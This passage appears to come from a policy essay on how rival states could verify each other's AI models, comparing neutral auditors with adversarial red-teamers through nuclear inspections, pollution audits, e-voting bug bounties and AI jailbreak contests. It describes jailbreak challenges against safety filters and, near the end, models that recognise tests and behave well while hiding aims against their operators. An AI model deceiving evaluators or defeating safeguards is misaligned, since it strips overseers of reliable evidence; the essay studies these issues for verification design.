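The IAEA can also quantify its conclusions. Its inspectors report how much nuclear material is unaccounted for over a period and how accurate that figure is. The agency's glossary, as quoted in Nuclear Policy 101, recommends a false alarm rate of 5 percent. No AI auditor can yet give a similar figure for a test that finds nothing.

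The IAEA is also a weak precedent for inspecting great powers, because its record mainly shows that strong states accept neutral inspection of weaker ones. Its full safeguards apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, made no such promise and accept inspections only at civilian sites they have offered. Washington and Moscow sent their own officers to check each other's missiles.

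The OPCW is better evidence, because the United States and Russia let its inspectors watch them destroy their declared chemical weapons. But when Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States also rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it worried about companies' proprietary information. An American AI developer could make the same objection to an auditor from almost anywhere.

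### Iran's refusals

In a single day in September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, the agency's head, Grossi (2023), said that they had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. He condemned the decision but conceded that Iran's agreement with the IAEA formally permitted it.

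Iran barred some IAEA inspectors because of their nationality. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) quotes Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, as reportedly saying that they came from "three European countries that regularly demonstrated harsh political behaviors". A diplomat in Vienna gave a slightly different account, according to Dawn, saying that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors from a team that already had no Americans or Britons. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi objected that Iran was making the agency's technical work depend on what the inspectors' home governments said about Iran. Eslami replied that Iran was within its rights.

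That December, according to Iran International, Eslami said Iran had accepted 120 inspectors. His figure and Grossi's can both be true, because a country can admit many inspectors and still exclude those most likely to notice a problem at an enrichment plant. The number of inspectors accepted is therefore a poor measure of the quality of an inspection.

Pressure from the Board, which was supposed to discourage refusals, didn't bring the inspectors back and became one of the things Iran was reacting to. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse its decision, and Eslami told Grossi the same month that Iran's position was unchanged. In November Iran gave preliminary agreement to consider four other experienced inspectors. A week later the Board passed another critical resolution. In December Iran turned the four down, blaming developments before the Board's session in a letter that the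 IAEA quotes in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

The refusals later became a small part of a much wider loss of access. After Israeli and American attacks in 2025 and 2026, inspectors reached only one declared Iranian nuclear site in the months before June 2026, the Bushehr power station, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The wars make it hard to say how much the excluded experts would have mattered.

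State A could do the same to AI auditors even more easily, because fewer people have the necessary skills. Suppose an auditor employs 30 testers, and four of them know how to search a model's weights for hidden triggers. State A could refuse those four and truthfully say it had accepted 26 of the 30. Identifying them would be simple, since good testers tend to publish their methods under their own names.

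Some refusals would be reasonable. Intelligence agencies took advantage of the UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, so State A has grounds to ask who its visitors really are. An agreement could borrow the OPCW's rule that the host cannot have anyone removed from a team once it has been notified of a visit. It could also let State A refuse, say, three people a year without giving a reason, if it accepts a replacement with the same speciality each time. Lawyers in some countries can reject a few jurors in a similar way. The arrangement would still fail if State A had already refused all but four of the world's specialists in a field.

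### Auditors at work in 2026

Independent testers already check AI companies, though not states. Their independence depends on who pays them, who gives them access and who decides what they can publish.

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures what leading models can do by themselves. Donors pay for most of its work. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. The companies decide what to show it, and METR has no official power to insist. It usually controls its own reports, but its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 came with a disclosure that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. (METR added that this was not true of the other reports on its website.)

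The AI Security Institute in London is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government. It too depends on invitations, since no British law obliges developers to submit models for testing. The institute publishes some findings and shares others only with developers or within government. It is willing to publish results that embarrass American companies. In August 2026 it reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents that ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), an article by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, opens with that report and treats it as fact. This is only one reader, but it suggests that a Chinese audience may accept bad news about American models from an American ally. The same audience might be more sceptical of a British report that found nothing wrong.

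A third arrangement, still mostly a plan, is to use embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside an AI company while it develops a model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies accept such evaluators. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the evaluators would have the same access as employees, including continuing access to training. They would check whether a model had crossed agreed danger thresholds.

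An evaluator who has followed a model through training is better placed than a visiting tester to notice if the company submits a tamer one for inspection. But the company would still control access and could presumably withdraw it. Zhao does not say who would pay the evaluators or who could withhold their reports. Both would matter a good deal to a suspicious government, especially given the record of auditors whose clients pay them.

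In June Amodei had proposed a system that would depend less on companies' goodwill. Qualified third parties would have to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The Decoder reports that a government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Under such a law, an American developer could no longer turn the testers away, but the American government could decide who counted as qualified.

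China has no equivalent of the embedded evaluator, Zhao says. Its regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, and they require some security assessments before a company offers an AI service to the public. In a published safety framework, a Chinese standards committee lists models deceiving their evaluators as a risk and asks developers to validate safety during training. But the framework is guidance and doesn't entitle an independent evaluator to stay inside a company. A reciprocal deal based on embedded evaluators would therefore require Beijing to create that role. In his September essay, Amodei also called for blocking chip sales to China and preserving the American lead, and Zhao expects Beijing to judge the safety proposal with that in mind.

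None of these auditors is neutral between the United States and China. METR is American, and its work depends on access from American companies. The London institute belongs to a close American ally. Even if evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are quite independent of those companies, China might still see them as part of the American side.

### Dong Ting's objection

In a fuller version of the Chinese complaint, Dong Ting argues that American institutions write most of the standards for judging whether a model is dangerous, and write them for American companies' products. When a company certifies a model as safe, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did the assessment alone. Some institutions then get full access to the model while others get none, and she thinks access follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. In her view, terms such as "safety case" and "responsible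 scaling" have become tools of industrial policy that protect American firms and make export controls look respectable.

She presents the sharpest version of this argument as Beijing's view rather than simply her own: an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models "cannot be separated from the interests of those companies". She contrasts this with Washington's view that a promise of safety is not very reassuring if nobody outside can verify it. She thinks each position hardens the other.

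The limits on foreign access to Claude Mythos give Dong some support, but a cautious owner of a model that finds software vulnerabilities might well keep it from a rival state for safety reasons alone. Dong accepts that the dangers are real. She argues that when the same words describe a danger and justify excluding a competitor, an outsider can't tell whether the purpose is safety or exclusion.

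She proposes third-party testing that others can replicate. She wants the two governments to start before they trust each other, because Cold War rivals began arms control without trust. Before release, testers would check a model's ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge and deceive people. After release, records that nobody can secretly alter would show which version ran and what it did, and cryptography could let outsiders confirm this without seeing the weights. She wants the checks to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. She admits the two sides would still argue over where to draw the red lines and where the test data came from.

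Most of Dong's objection would still stand if an auditor from Singapore applied a danger threshold written in San Francisco. To meet it, the two states would have to agree on the tests and the danger thresholds as well as the auditor.

Replication is also difficult. State C's auditors could prove a flaw by replaying the attack that exposed it, but they cannot confirm a null result this way. Anyone could repeat a fixed set of published questions, but the host could prepare its model for them.

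### Who is left

An international inspectorate is the most obvious candidate. Its neutrality would probably come from balancing rival states against each other. Thirteen of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, according to Wasil and colleagues, and a similar AI agency would almost certainly give seats to both the United States and China. Neither could run the agency alone, and each could watch for signs that the other was influencing it. No such agency exists, though, and the two governments would have to negotiate its creation when they have only just begun to talk about AI.

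Using auditors from a third country would be quicker. Dong mentions researchers in Europe and Singapore as partners for American and Chinese scientists. Most European governments are American allies, and if relations soured, Beijing might treat their experts as Iran treated the French and German inspectors. Singapore has close ties with both powers and its own AI safety institute. Some American officials would still worry about its business links with China, and some Chinese officials about the US Navy ships that call there. The two governments may have to accept auditors from a country they both distrust about equally.

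Finding skilled testers is a harder problem. Many of the people who are best at attacking advanced models work for American companies, Chinese companies or the British institute. An auditor that followed the OPCW's rule for challenge inspections, which excludes nationals of either side, would lose the first two groups. It could train its own staff, who could practise on downloadable Chinese models, but they would get less practice against the newest closed models, which are the ones in dispute.

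Auditors also need an AI model to generate attacks in bulk. The strongest models are American and closed. If State C's auditors rented one to test another American model, their attacks would pass through an American company's computers. They could keep the attacks secret by downloading a Chinese model and running it privately, but the US government might then doubt the results.

A rich small country could probably afford the computing power. Developers rarely reveal the size of their best models, but suppose one has two trillion weights and each takes up one byte, for a total of 2,000 gigabytes. A leading AI chip holds about 190 gigabytes, so 11 chips could store the model and 16 would leave room to run it. Fully retraining it, as the most thorough fine-tuning does, takes around 16 bytes per weight with common methods, or roughly 170 chips. Lighter methods of fine-tuning need far fewer. The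 country could buy that many if the United States, which controls exports of the best chips, allowed it. Testing thousands of attacks quickly would take more, but still far less than developers use to train such models.

It is much less clear where to put the chips. State A is unlikely to send its weights to Singapore, where thieves from any country might steal them. If the auditors work on State A's own computers, State A's engineers can watch their attacks and perhaps interfere with the results. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, point towards a compromise using small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Each side would need to be confident that the other had not tampered with the machines, including the chips, and one side may distrust the chips' supplier. Baker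 and colleagues list building such clusters as an unsolved research problem.

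## Whether a motivated tester finds more

Even with enough chips and a safe place to put them, neutral auditors might try less hard than State B's experts, whose own country could suffer the epidemic. But "motivation" can mean several things, and neutral auditors could acquire some of them more easily than others.

### Wanting, pay, skill and time

People who say that a rival would find more flaws often mean that its testers would have stronger motives, more skill and more time, all at once. A tester may want to find flaws because she fears what the model could do, dislikes its owner, or hopes for a reward. She may also be unusually good at the work, or have six months for it when others have a week.

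Suppose each try has a chance *s* of exposing a serious flaw, and a tester makes *n* independent tries. The detection rate is then

d = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

Skill raises *s* and time raises *n*. Desire and pay are not in the formula because they help only by getting the tester to make more tries or think harder about each one. Extra tries can make up for weaker skill, as they did for State C's auditors when State A allowed them ten times as many. But if nobody on the team knows the relevant biology, *s* may be close to zero for the flaw that matters, and even 10,000 tries will hardly help.

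State B's experts presumably want to find flaws, and if State B is the United States or China, they probably have the skill. How much time they have depends on State A.

### The economists' case for partisans

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) make a formal argument for partisans in *Advocates*, which asks why courts rely on opposing lawyers when one impartial investigator could look for both sides' evidence. Their answer has more to do with how advocates are paid than with how strongly they believe in their side.

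In a simplified version, a decision-maker can side with one party, side with the other, or leave things as they are. Searching for one party's evidence costs *c* and succeeds with probability *x*. She leaves things as they are if evidence turns up for neither party, or for both, because then it cancels out. She cannot see how hard anyone worked, and she can tie pay only to her final decision.

Suppose she hires a single investigator. If he searches thoroughly and finds evidence for both parties, she ends up making the same decision as if he had stayed in bed. She can't reward that decision without rewarding idleness, so she pays him an amount *w* only when she sides with somebody. By searching for one party's evidence, he earns *w* with probability *x*. By searching for both, he earns it with probability 2x(1 − x), because he has to find exactly one of the two. The second search is worth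 his while only if

w ≥ c / [x(1 − 2x)].

As *x* approaches one half, the required payment grows without limit. Above one half, no payment is enough, because a second search is more likely to cancel his first discovery than to produce a result.

Now suppose she hires two advocates and pays each one only for a decision in her own party's favour. If both search, each wins with probability *x*(1 − *x*), so a payment of *c* / [*x*(1 − *x*)] for a win is enough to make searching worthwhile. With *x* at 0.4 and *c* at 1, the single investigator needs 12.5 for each successful result, which costs the decision-maker 6 on average. The two advocates together cost her 2 on average, which equals the cost of their work. If the investigator can hide evidence, he can also collect his fee when he finds something for both parties, by hiding the evidence for one of them.

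Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He compared an arbitrator who investigates with one who hears the interested parties. The second, adversarial procedure did better, even assuming that the investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. Shin attributes this to increasing returns, because each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before. Part of the intuition is that if a party very probably knows the truth but offers no evidence, the truth is probably bad for that party.

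### Which assumptions fail

These arguments apply only partly to model testing. Dewatripont and Tirole's investigator is hard to pay because his reward depends on the decision. An AI auditor could be paid for the flaws he demonstrates, since other people can replay the attacks. This strengthens the case for a neutral auditor, though perhaps not enough to make him cheaper than a partisan. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to contracts that pay for information and still concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

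A bigger difference is that the evidence in a model test is almost all on one side. A tester can show that a model has a serious flaw, but no transcript can show that it has none. An auditor who finds a flaw won't later find a proof of safety that cancels it, so the problem that made a second search unprofitable mostly disappears.

This also weakens the application of Shin's result. Suppose a flaw seemed 50 percent likely before a test that found nothing. Raising the detection rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the flaw's probability after the test from 47 to 33 percent, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers it from 33 to 9 percent. The returns increase, much as Shin describes, but they do so for any honest tester who looks for flaws and reports none, including a neutral one. State B's experts keep an advantage only if their detection rate is higher to begin with.

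Both theories also assume two opposing parties. State B's visiting experts would be one, and State A's engineers would have to act as the other by disputing how serious each finding is. The engineers know the model far better than the visitors do, and one side may also have more money. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, calculate that adversarial trials deliver a given level of justice at lower cost, but that each side's wealth limits how much it can investigate. The United States and China can both afford a large team, but a small country that doubts a large one's model may not be able to.

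Other economists are less sure that partisans do better, even in court. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model the adversarial system as a comparison of the most favourable evidence from each side, and the inquisitorial system as an average of all the evidence. Neither system is always better. For red-teaming, this distinction favours the partisan, because a state that fears an epidemic cares about the model's worst answer rather than its average one. But both states need the average if they want to know how often a known attack works.

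*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) identifies a drawback of choosing testers for their zeal. In its model, an adviser who disagrees more with the decision-maker searches harder, partly to persuade the decision-maker, but discloses less of what the search finds. State B's experts disagree most with State A. They probably share their own government's suspicions, so they have little need to persuade it. If State B wanted a tester with that incentive to persuade its own government, it might do better to include an expert who thinks State A's AI is safe.

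### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place among textile mills in Gujarat, India. The state requires many heavily polluting factories to submit an audit every year, and the factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

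At those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80 percent, and the plants under it later polluted less.

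This experiment comes closer than any other evidence here to separating motive from skill. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 in the second year), and they reported higher pollution where the factory wasn't paying them. They had the same staff and equipment in both places, so Duflo and colleagues could rule out better auditors joining the new scheme as the explanation.

The researchers could not tell which of the changes produced the results, because they introduced most of them together. Pay mattered at least because auditors had to cover their costs. Factories had been paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements. But higher pay alone seems unlikely to explain the results. The researchers estimated that proper audits added about 26,000 rupees to an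 auditor's costs, while average pay rose by only 21,000. Fear of the re-checks and of losing future work was probably part of the reason too. When the accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution also jumped at plants in the new system, compared with plants still under the old one. That suggests the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so the researchers had no randomly chosen group that worked under the other reforms alone.

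The reform didn't make everyone honest. Under the new system, 39 percent of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with only 14 percent of the engineers' readings.

If State A chooses and pays the neutral auditors, they have a reason to please it, whatever their nationality. Paying them from a central pool that both states fund would remove much of that pressure. Random assignment would be harder, because there may be only three or four organisations in the world that could test a leading model, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms.

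The Gujarat case is a weaker guide to finding flaws. Its auditors knew how to measure smoke and had reasons not to report it, whereas an honest AI auditor may miss a flaw because she never thought of the right attack. Repeating the audit is less likely to expose that failure, since a second team may not think of the attack either. A closer equivalent to Gujarat's re-measurement would be to plant flaws in a model and check whether the auditors find them.

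### Experts who pick a side

State B's experts would be working for one side, and psychologists have tested how that affects professional judgement. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sexual offenders' risk of reoffending. The researchers let some experts believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts attended a two-day training workshop and later met a real lawyer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Each expert received the same four files.

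Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which puts the average prosecution expert above about 80 percent of the defence experts if scores follow a bell curve. The effect was much larger on the more subjective of the two scoring tools, and not every expert showed it.

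Murrie and colleagues could attribute the gap to the supposed employer because they ran an experiment. Records of real cases cannot show whether the employer caused a gap, as *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains, because lawyers may hire experts who already agree with them. State B would surely do some of this too, and few of the people who volunteer to spend a month attacking State A's model are likely to admire it.

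A newer experiment added a neutral group and found a smaller effect. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. Participants read a letter saying they were working for the defence, for the alleged victim's lawyer or for the court. The groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but their choice of evidence did. The defence group cited more evidence against the child's statement than the alleged victim's group. The court's group fell between the two in the overall pattern but did not differ significantly from either.

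The participants were mostly students and early-career psychologists who spent about half an hour on the task for a small voucher, so they may not represent senior experts well. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier studies that used the same materials, only one of which found a bias. They also tried having people compare rival explanations in a grid, but this made no significant difference.

Neither experiment measured how much people find, because all the participants worked from evidence already in a file, while a red-teamer has to produce it. The experiments do suggest that State B's experts might, perhaps sincerely, score a borderline reply as more dangerous than neutral auditors would, especially if the scoring scale is vague. Setting a precise scale before the test should reduce this problem.

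Selecting evidence one-sidedly matters less during the search, because a tester who ignores a hundred harmless answers to pursue one odd one is doing her job well.

### A Swiss voting system

In 2019 Switzerland used several kinds of testing on a new version of Swiss Post's online voting system, which the national postal service wanted cantons to use. Federal rules required certification, and an accredited body carried out an intrusion test as part of that process, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*. The authorities also required Swiss Post to publish the source code and invite the public to attack the system.

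The public attack on Swiss Post's online voting system ran for four weeks from 25 February. PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* reported rewards from 100 francs for a minor improvement to 50,000 for a way of altering votes undetected. About 3,200 people from 137 countries took part, according to Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019). They submitted 173 findings, of which the authorities and Swiss Post confirmed 16, none of them critical.

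The headcount is a weak measure of how many people tested the system. Only 822 of those who registered, about a quarter, asked for the electronic voting cards they needed to take part in the mock vote. The rest may have read some code or done nothing.

People who read the source code did find serious flaws. By the end of the public attack, Swiss Post had received 84 findings on the code, three of which it classed as critical. In March, the researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed that someone running or supplying part of the system could change votes and still produce a mathematical proof that the count was correct. They had declined to sign any non-disclosure agreement, and contacted Swiss Post as a courtesy. Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain in *How not to prove your election outcome* that the three used copies of the code already circulating online.

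Accounts differ on whether the new version had passed certification. Swiss Post described its published code as certified, in a statement reproduced in the International Post Corporation's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019). Haines and colleagues write that an application to certify the new version was still pending when they began. The older version, which four cantons had been using since 2016, undoubtedly had a certificate for use by up to half of voters, and it shared one of the flaws. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation, saying that this error would have produced invalid votes that officials would have noticed at the count. It withdrew the system from the May 2019 vote, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* announced a review of the certification procedure.

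A handful of cryptographers with the code therefore found what thousands of attackers, paid or hoping to be paid, had missed. Skill probably matters more than money or numbers, but the groups were doing different jobs. The public attackers mostly went after a running system, while the researchers examined the mathematics inside it. Access to the code mattered as well as expertise. The case also gives little support to the idea that a tester needs a national stake, since Lewis worked in Canada, Pereira in Belgium, Teague in Australia and Haines in Norway.

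Haines and colleagues credit the Swiss rule that lets anyone study the code and publish the results. Without such protection, they write, only people who want to exploit a flaw quietly have an incentive to look for it. This is a concern for any test in which State B's experts report only to State B.

Swiss Post has kept paying people to attack its e-voting system. In one later programme for invited testers, it paid out €49,450, of which €47,500 rewarded the testers' expertise and the severity of their findings (Swiss Post's *Results from the private bug bounty programme*). So bounties can attract people who find important flaws. In 2024 it raised the top reward to 250,000 francs and paid out 4,500, according to Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test*. The next year's attackers submitted 26 reports, none of them about the cryptography or source code, and earned €500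 in total (Swiss Post's *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test*). The system may have become much safer, or the best cryptographers may not have taken part that August.

### AI contests and bounties

AI companies and researchers ran much larger contests in 2025. In one public competition, described in the paper *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of them, roughly one in 30, succeeded. These agents are old by now, so the rate is weak evidence about the models that States A and B would dispute. The contest does show that prizes can attract a very large number of attempts from people with no quarrel with the model's owner.

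Two tests of a safeguard at Anthropic show that one null result may be weak evidence that a safeguard works. The company had built filters to stop its model from helping with dangerous weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would defeat them across a set of forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the problem, and none fully succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week. During that week, 339 people spent around 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels, one of them with a method that worked generally.

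The difference could have come from the larger crowd, the prizes that Anthropic announced after the public test had begun, or changes to the filters. Anthropic had changed the filters between the tests, partly because the first version refused too many harmless requests. Nobody can tell from these figures how much each factor contributed. The average participant spent about 16 hours in the first test and 11 in the second. Twenty full-time experts working for three months would put in around 10,400 hours, more than both crowds together.

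In another comparison from 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from several AI companies and universities attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the inventors had reported that attacks almost never worked. People who want a defence to fail seem to find more weaknesses than the people who built it. But these researchers were also very skilled and attacked after the defences were published, so motive can't explain the whole difference. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on State A's own tests, but because neither group was neutral, it doesn't show that State B's testers would find more than State C's.

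None of these studies counts the flaws testers find while separating the effect of motive from the effects of skill and the number of testers. Duflo and colleagues hold skill nearly constant but measure how honestly auditors report. The forensic experiments vary experts' allegiance but measure their judgement. The contests count successful attacks, but entrants choose to take part and differ in ability and effort.

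A better experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit 120 experienced red-teamers, randomly assign each to receive a flat fee, a bonus for each flaw, or a story about which side they were helping, and give them all the same model and the same number of hours. Until someone does this, the claim that hostility itself leads a rival's testers to find more flaws is plausible but largely untested.

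### How much a neutral could match

Neutral auditors could probably match most of the rival's effort, because they can pay for it. Bounties are an obvious way to do this, but they work worst when flaws are rare. Suppose a skilled tester can earn $4,000 a week elsewhere and has a 2 percent chance each week of finding a serious flaw. The bounty must be $200,000 for the search to pay as well as her usual work. If her chance falls to 0.2 percent, it must be $2 million. A tester who cares about money will stop once flaws are too rare for the bounty to be worthwhile, which is about when State B would most want her to continue.

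Salaries deal with this better. At $4,000 a week, 20 testers would cost about $1 million for three months, a small sum for either government. Salaried testers can slack, so the auditor could add a bonus for each flaw that someone else can replay. The bonus should depend on severity. Swiss Post and the authorities confirmed only 16 of 173 findings from the 2019 attack, and paying by the page would presumably attract even more worthless reports.

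A second team can check the first team's work. If one team finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four are on both lists, then the first team caught half of what the second one found. If it also caught about half of all the flaws, there are about 20, of which the two teams together have found 14. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to catch the easy flaws, and the method gives no number when neither team finds anything. But it would make laziness much easier to notice, and the two teams would have a reason to outdo each other. That recovers some of the competition that the economists like about advocates, without giving either team a reason to favor a country.

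Higher pay can increase testers' effort more easily than their skill. An auditor that cannot hire Americans or Chinese loses many of the best people, whatever salary it offers. The Swiss case is mildly encouraging because a few specialists from four other countries were enough, although they had access to the code. Neutral auditors may therefore gain more from deeper access to the model than from larger prizes.

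State B's experts are likely to have the largest advantage over neutral auditors in finding flaws that only State B knows to look for. If State B fears a weakness in its own power grid and won't describe it to anyone, neutral auditors will test for that danger only by chance, however well they are paid. The auditors should do nearly as well as State B's experts on dangers that everyone fears, such as help with making a pathogen, provided they can hire the right biologists.

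## Whose report each government would believe

Even if State C's auditors and State B's experts found the same flaws, their reports could have very different effects, because State B, State A and other governments would not trust the two teams equally.

### What a clean report is worth

The earlier formula for a null result assumed an honest tester. To drop that assumption, let *h* be the chance, in the reader's eyes, that the tester reports honestly, and suppose that a dishonest tester always says "clean". That covers an auditor who takes a bribe, and also one whose superiors quietly delete a finding after a phone call from State A. The effective detection rate is then *hd*. After a clean report, the remaining chance of a serious flaw is

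p(1 − hd) / [p(1 − hd) + 1 − p].

The numerator is the chance that a flaw exists and the reader hears nothing about it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that no flaw exists.

Suppose State B thinks a model has a 30 percent chance of a serious flaw. In 1,000 such cases, 300 models would have a flaw and 700 would not, and every tester would report those 700 as clean. State B's own team, which its government trusts completely, detects 80 percent of flaws, so it misses 60. Of its 760 clean reports, 60 are wrong, so after a clean report State B puts the chance of a flaw at about 8 percent. Suppose neutral auditors detect 70 percent of flaws, and State B thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they are honest. It then expects them to report only 147 of the 300 flaws. The other 153 would be among 853 clean reports, so a clean report leaves State B's estimate at about 18 percent. State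 B would attribute 63 of those 153 to honest auditors missing the flaw and 90 to dishonest auditors hiding it.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show what State B gains from trusting the auditors more. With the prior chance still at 30 percent, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is:

| Honesty, in State B's eyes | Detection rate 0.7 | Detection rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 19% |
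| 0.7 | 18% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 4% |

Better detection does little to reassure State B if it distrusts the tester. When State B puts the tester's honesty at 0.5, raising the detection rate from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers its estimated chance of a flaw after a clean report by three percentage points, compared with seven at full trust. Extra testing time doesn't solve this. Even if auditors with an honesty of 0.7 found every flaw, State B would still see about an 11 percent chance of a flaw after a clean report, because it would think there was a 30 percent chance that they were hiding something.

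State B can check some of the auditors' work instead of trusting them. If the auditors record every request and reply, State B's engineers can read the log and rerun a few hundred randomly chosen entries, though the log may contain secrets that State A wants to keep. State B would also have more reason to believe the auditors if they had a history of embarrassing both governments, or if somebody else might later find a flaw they hid. But the formula probably overestimates how reliable the auditors are, because it assumes they are equally likely to be honest whatever they find. State A would surely press them harder over a grave flaw than over a small one.

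### When the rival says it found nothing

Other governments, which can't question State B's experts in private, would put different numbers into the same formula. If State A uses the model to run its power grid or its army's software, an attack that makes the model fail is a weapon, and State B could report it or keep it secret. Governments already face this choice with ordinary software. In 2017, hackers caused damage around the world with an attack on Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had reportedly kept secret for years.

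Suppose a third government agrees that State B's team has a detection rate of 0.8, but thinks there is only a 0.5 chance that the team will report honestly. A clean report from that team lowers the probability it assigns to a problem in the model from 30 percent to 20 percent. If it thinks the neutral auditors have a detection rate of 0.7 and a 0.95 chance of reporting honestly, their clean report lowers that probability from 30 percent to 13 percent. The third government therefore learns more from the auditors, even though State B learns more from its own team.

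The credibility of a rival's report depends largely on whom the flaw would hurt. If State A's model helps amateurs make pathogens, State B is threatened too and needs State A to fix the flaw. State B would also benefit from announcing it. A hostile team's clean report on that danger should therefore be fairly convincing, since the team had strong reasons to report any flaw it found. State B has more reason to stay silent about a flaw that would hurt only State A.

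State A has one advantage over the other readers. If the test runs on its computers and it can see the requests, its records will contain any attack that succeeds during the test. But it might not recognise the attack among tens of thousands of attempts, and a careful team could notice a promising lead, drop it, and finish the work at home on a similar model.

It seems more likely that State B's experts would withhold their best attacks, since State A could observe any attack they used and train the model to resist it. A report of no successful attacks would then show only that the attacks State B was willing to reveal had failed, which should do little to reassure State A.

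State B shouldn't either. If its team holds back its best methods and its detection rate drops from 0.8 to 0.5, State B ends up at about 18 percent, the same as with the neutral auditors it only partly trusts. So the case for sending its own people depends partly on whether it is willing to give up some good attacks.

### Flaws that anyone can check

A government needs to trust the testers much less to believe a reported flaw than to believe a clean report, because replaying the test usually shows whether State B's experts invented the flaw. If they report that the model writes defective code for a water plant, State A's engineers can also run the code in a simulator to see whether it fails. Biologists still need to judge instructions for a pathogen, and governments with few biologists of their own would have to rely on those from elsewhere, preferably from a state other than State B.

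A claim about a model's hidden aims needs far more trust. Suppose State B's experts report that the model behaves well in tests because it recognises them, and that it would work against its operators once deployed. Their evidence could be how it acted in an invented situation, what it wrote while reasoning, or a pattern in its internal workings. State A can reproduce all of this and still reject the interpretation, arguing that the model was confused by a strange scenario or was playing the part the scenario seemed to call for.

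Suppose State A initially thinks a claim is 10 percent likely to be true. A clean replay might be a thousand times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, so seeing one should raise State A's estimate to 99 percent. A suspicious episode might be only three times likelier, which should raise the estimate to 25 percent. Even the 25 percent figure assumes that State B's experts didn't run 500 scenarios and report the most sinister one. With enough scenarios, a harmless model will produce something that looks bad, so State A would have to trust the team's account of everything it left out.

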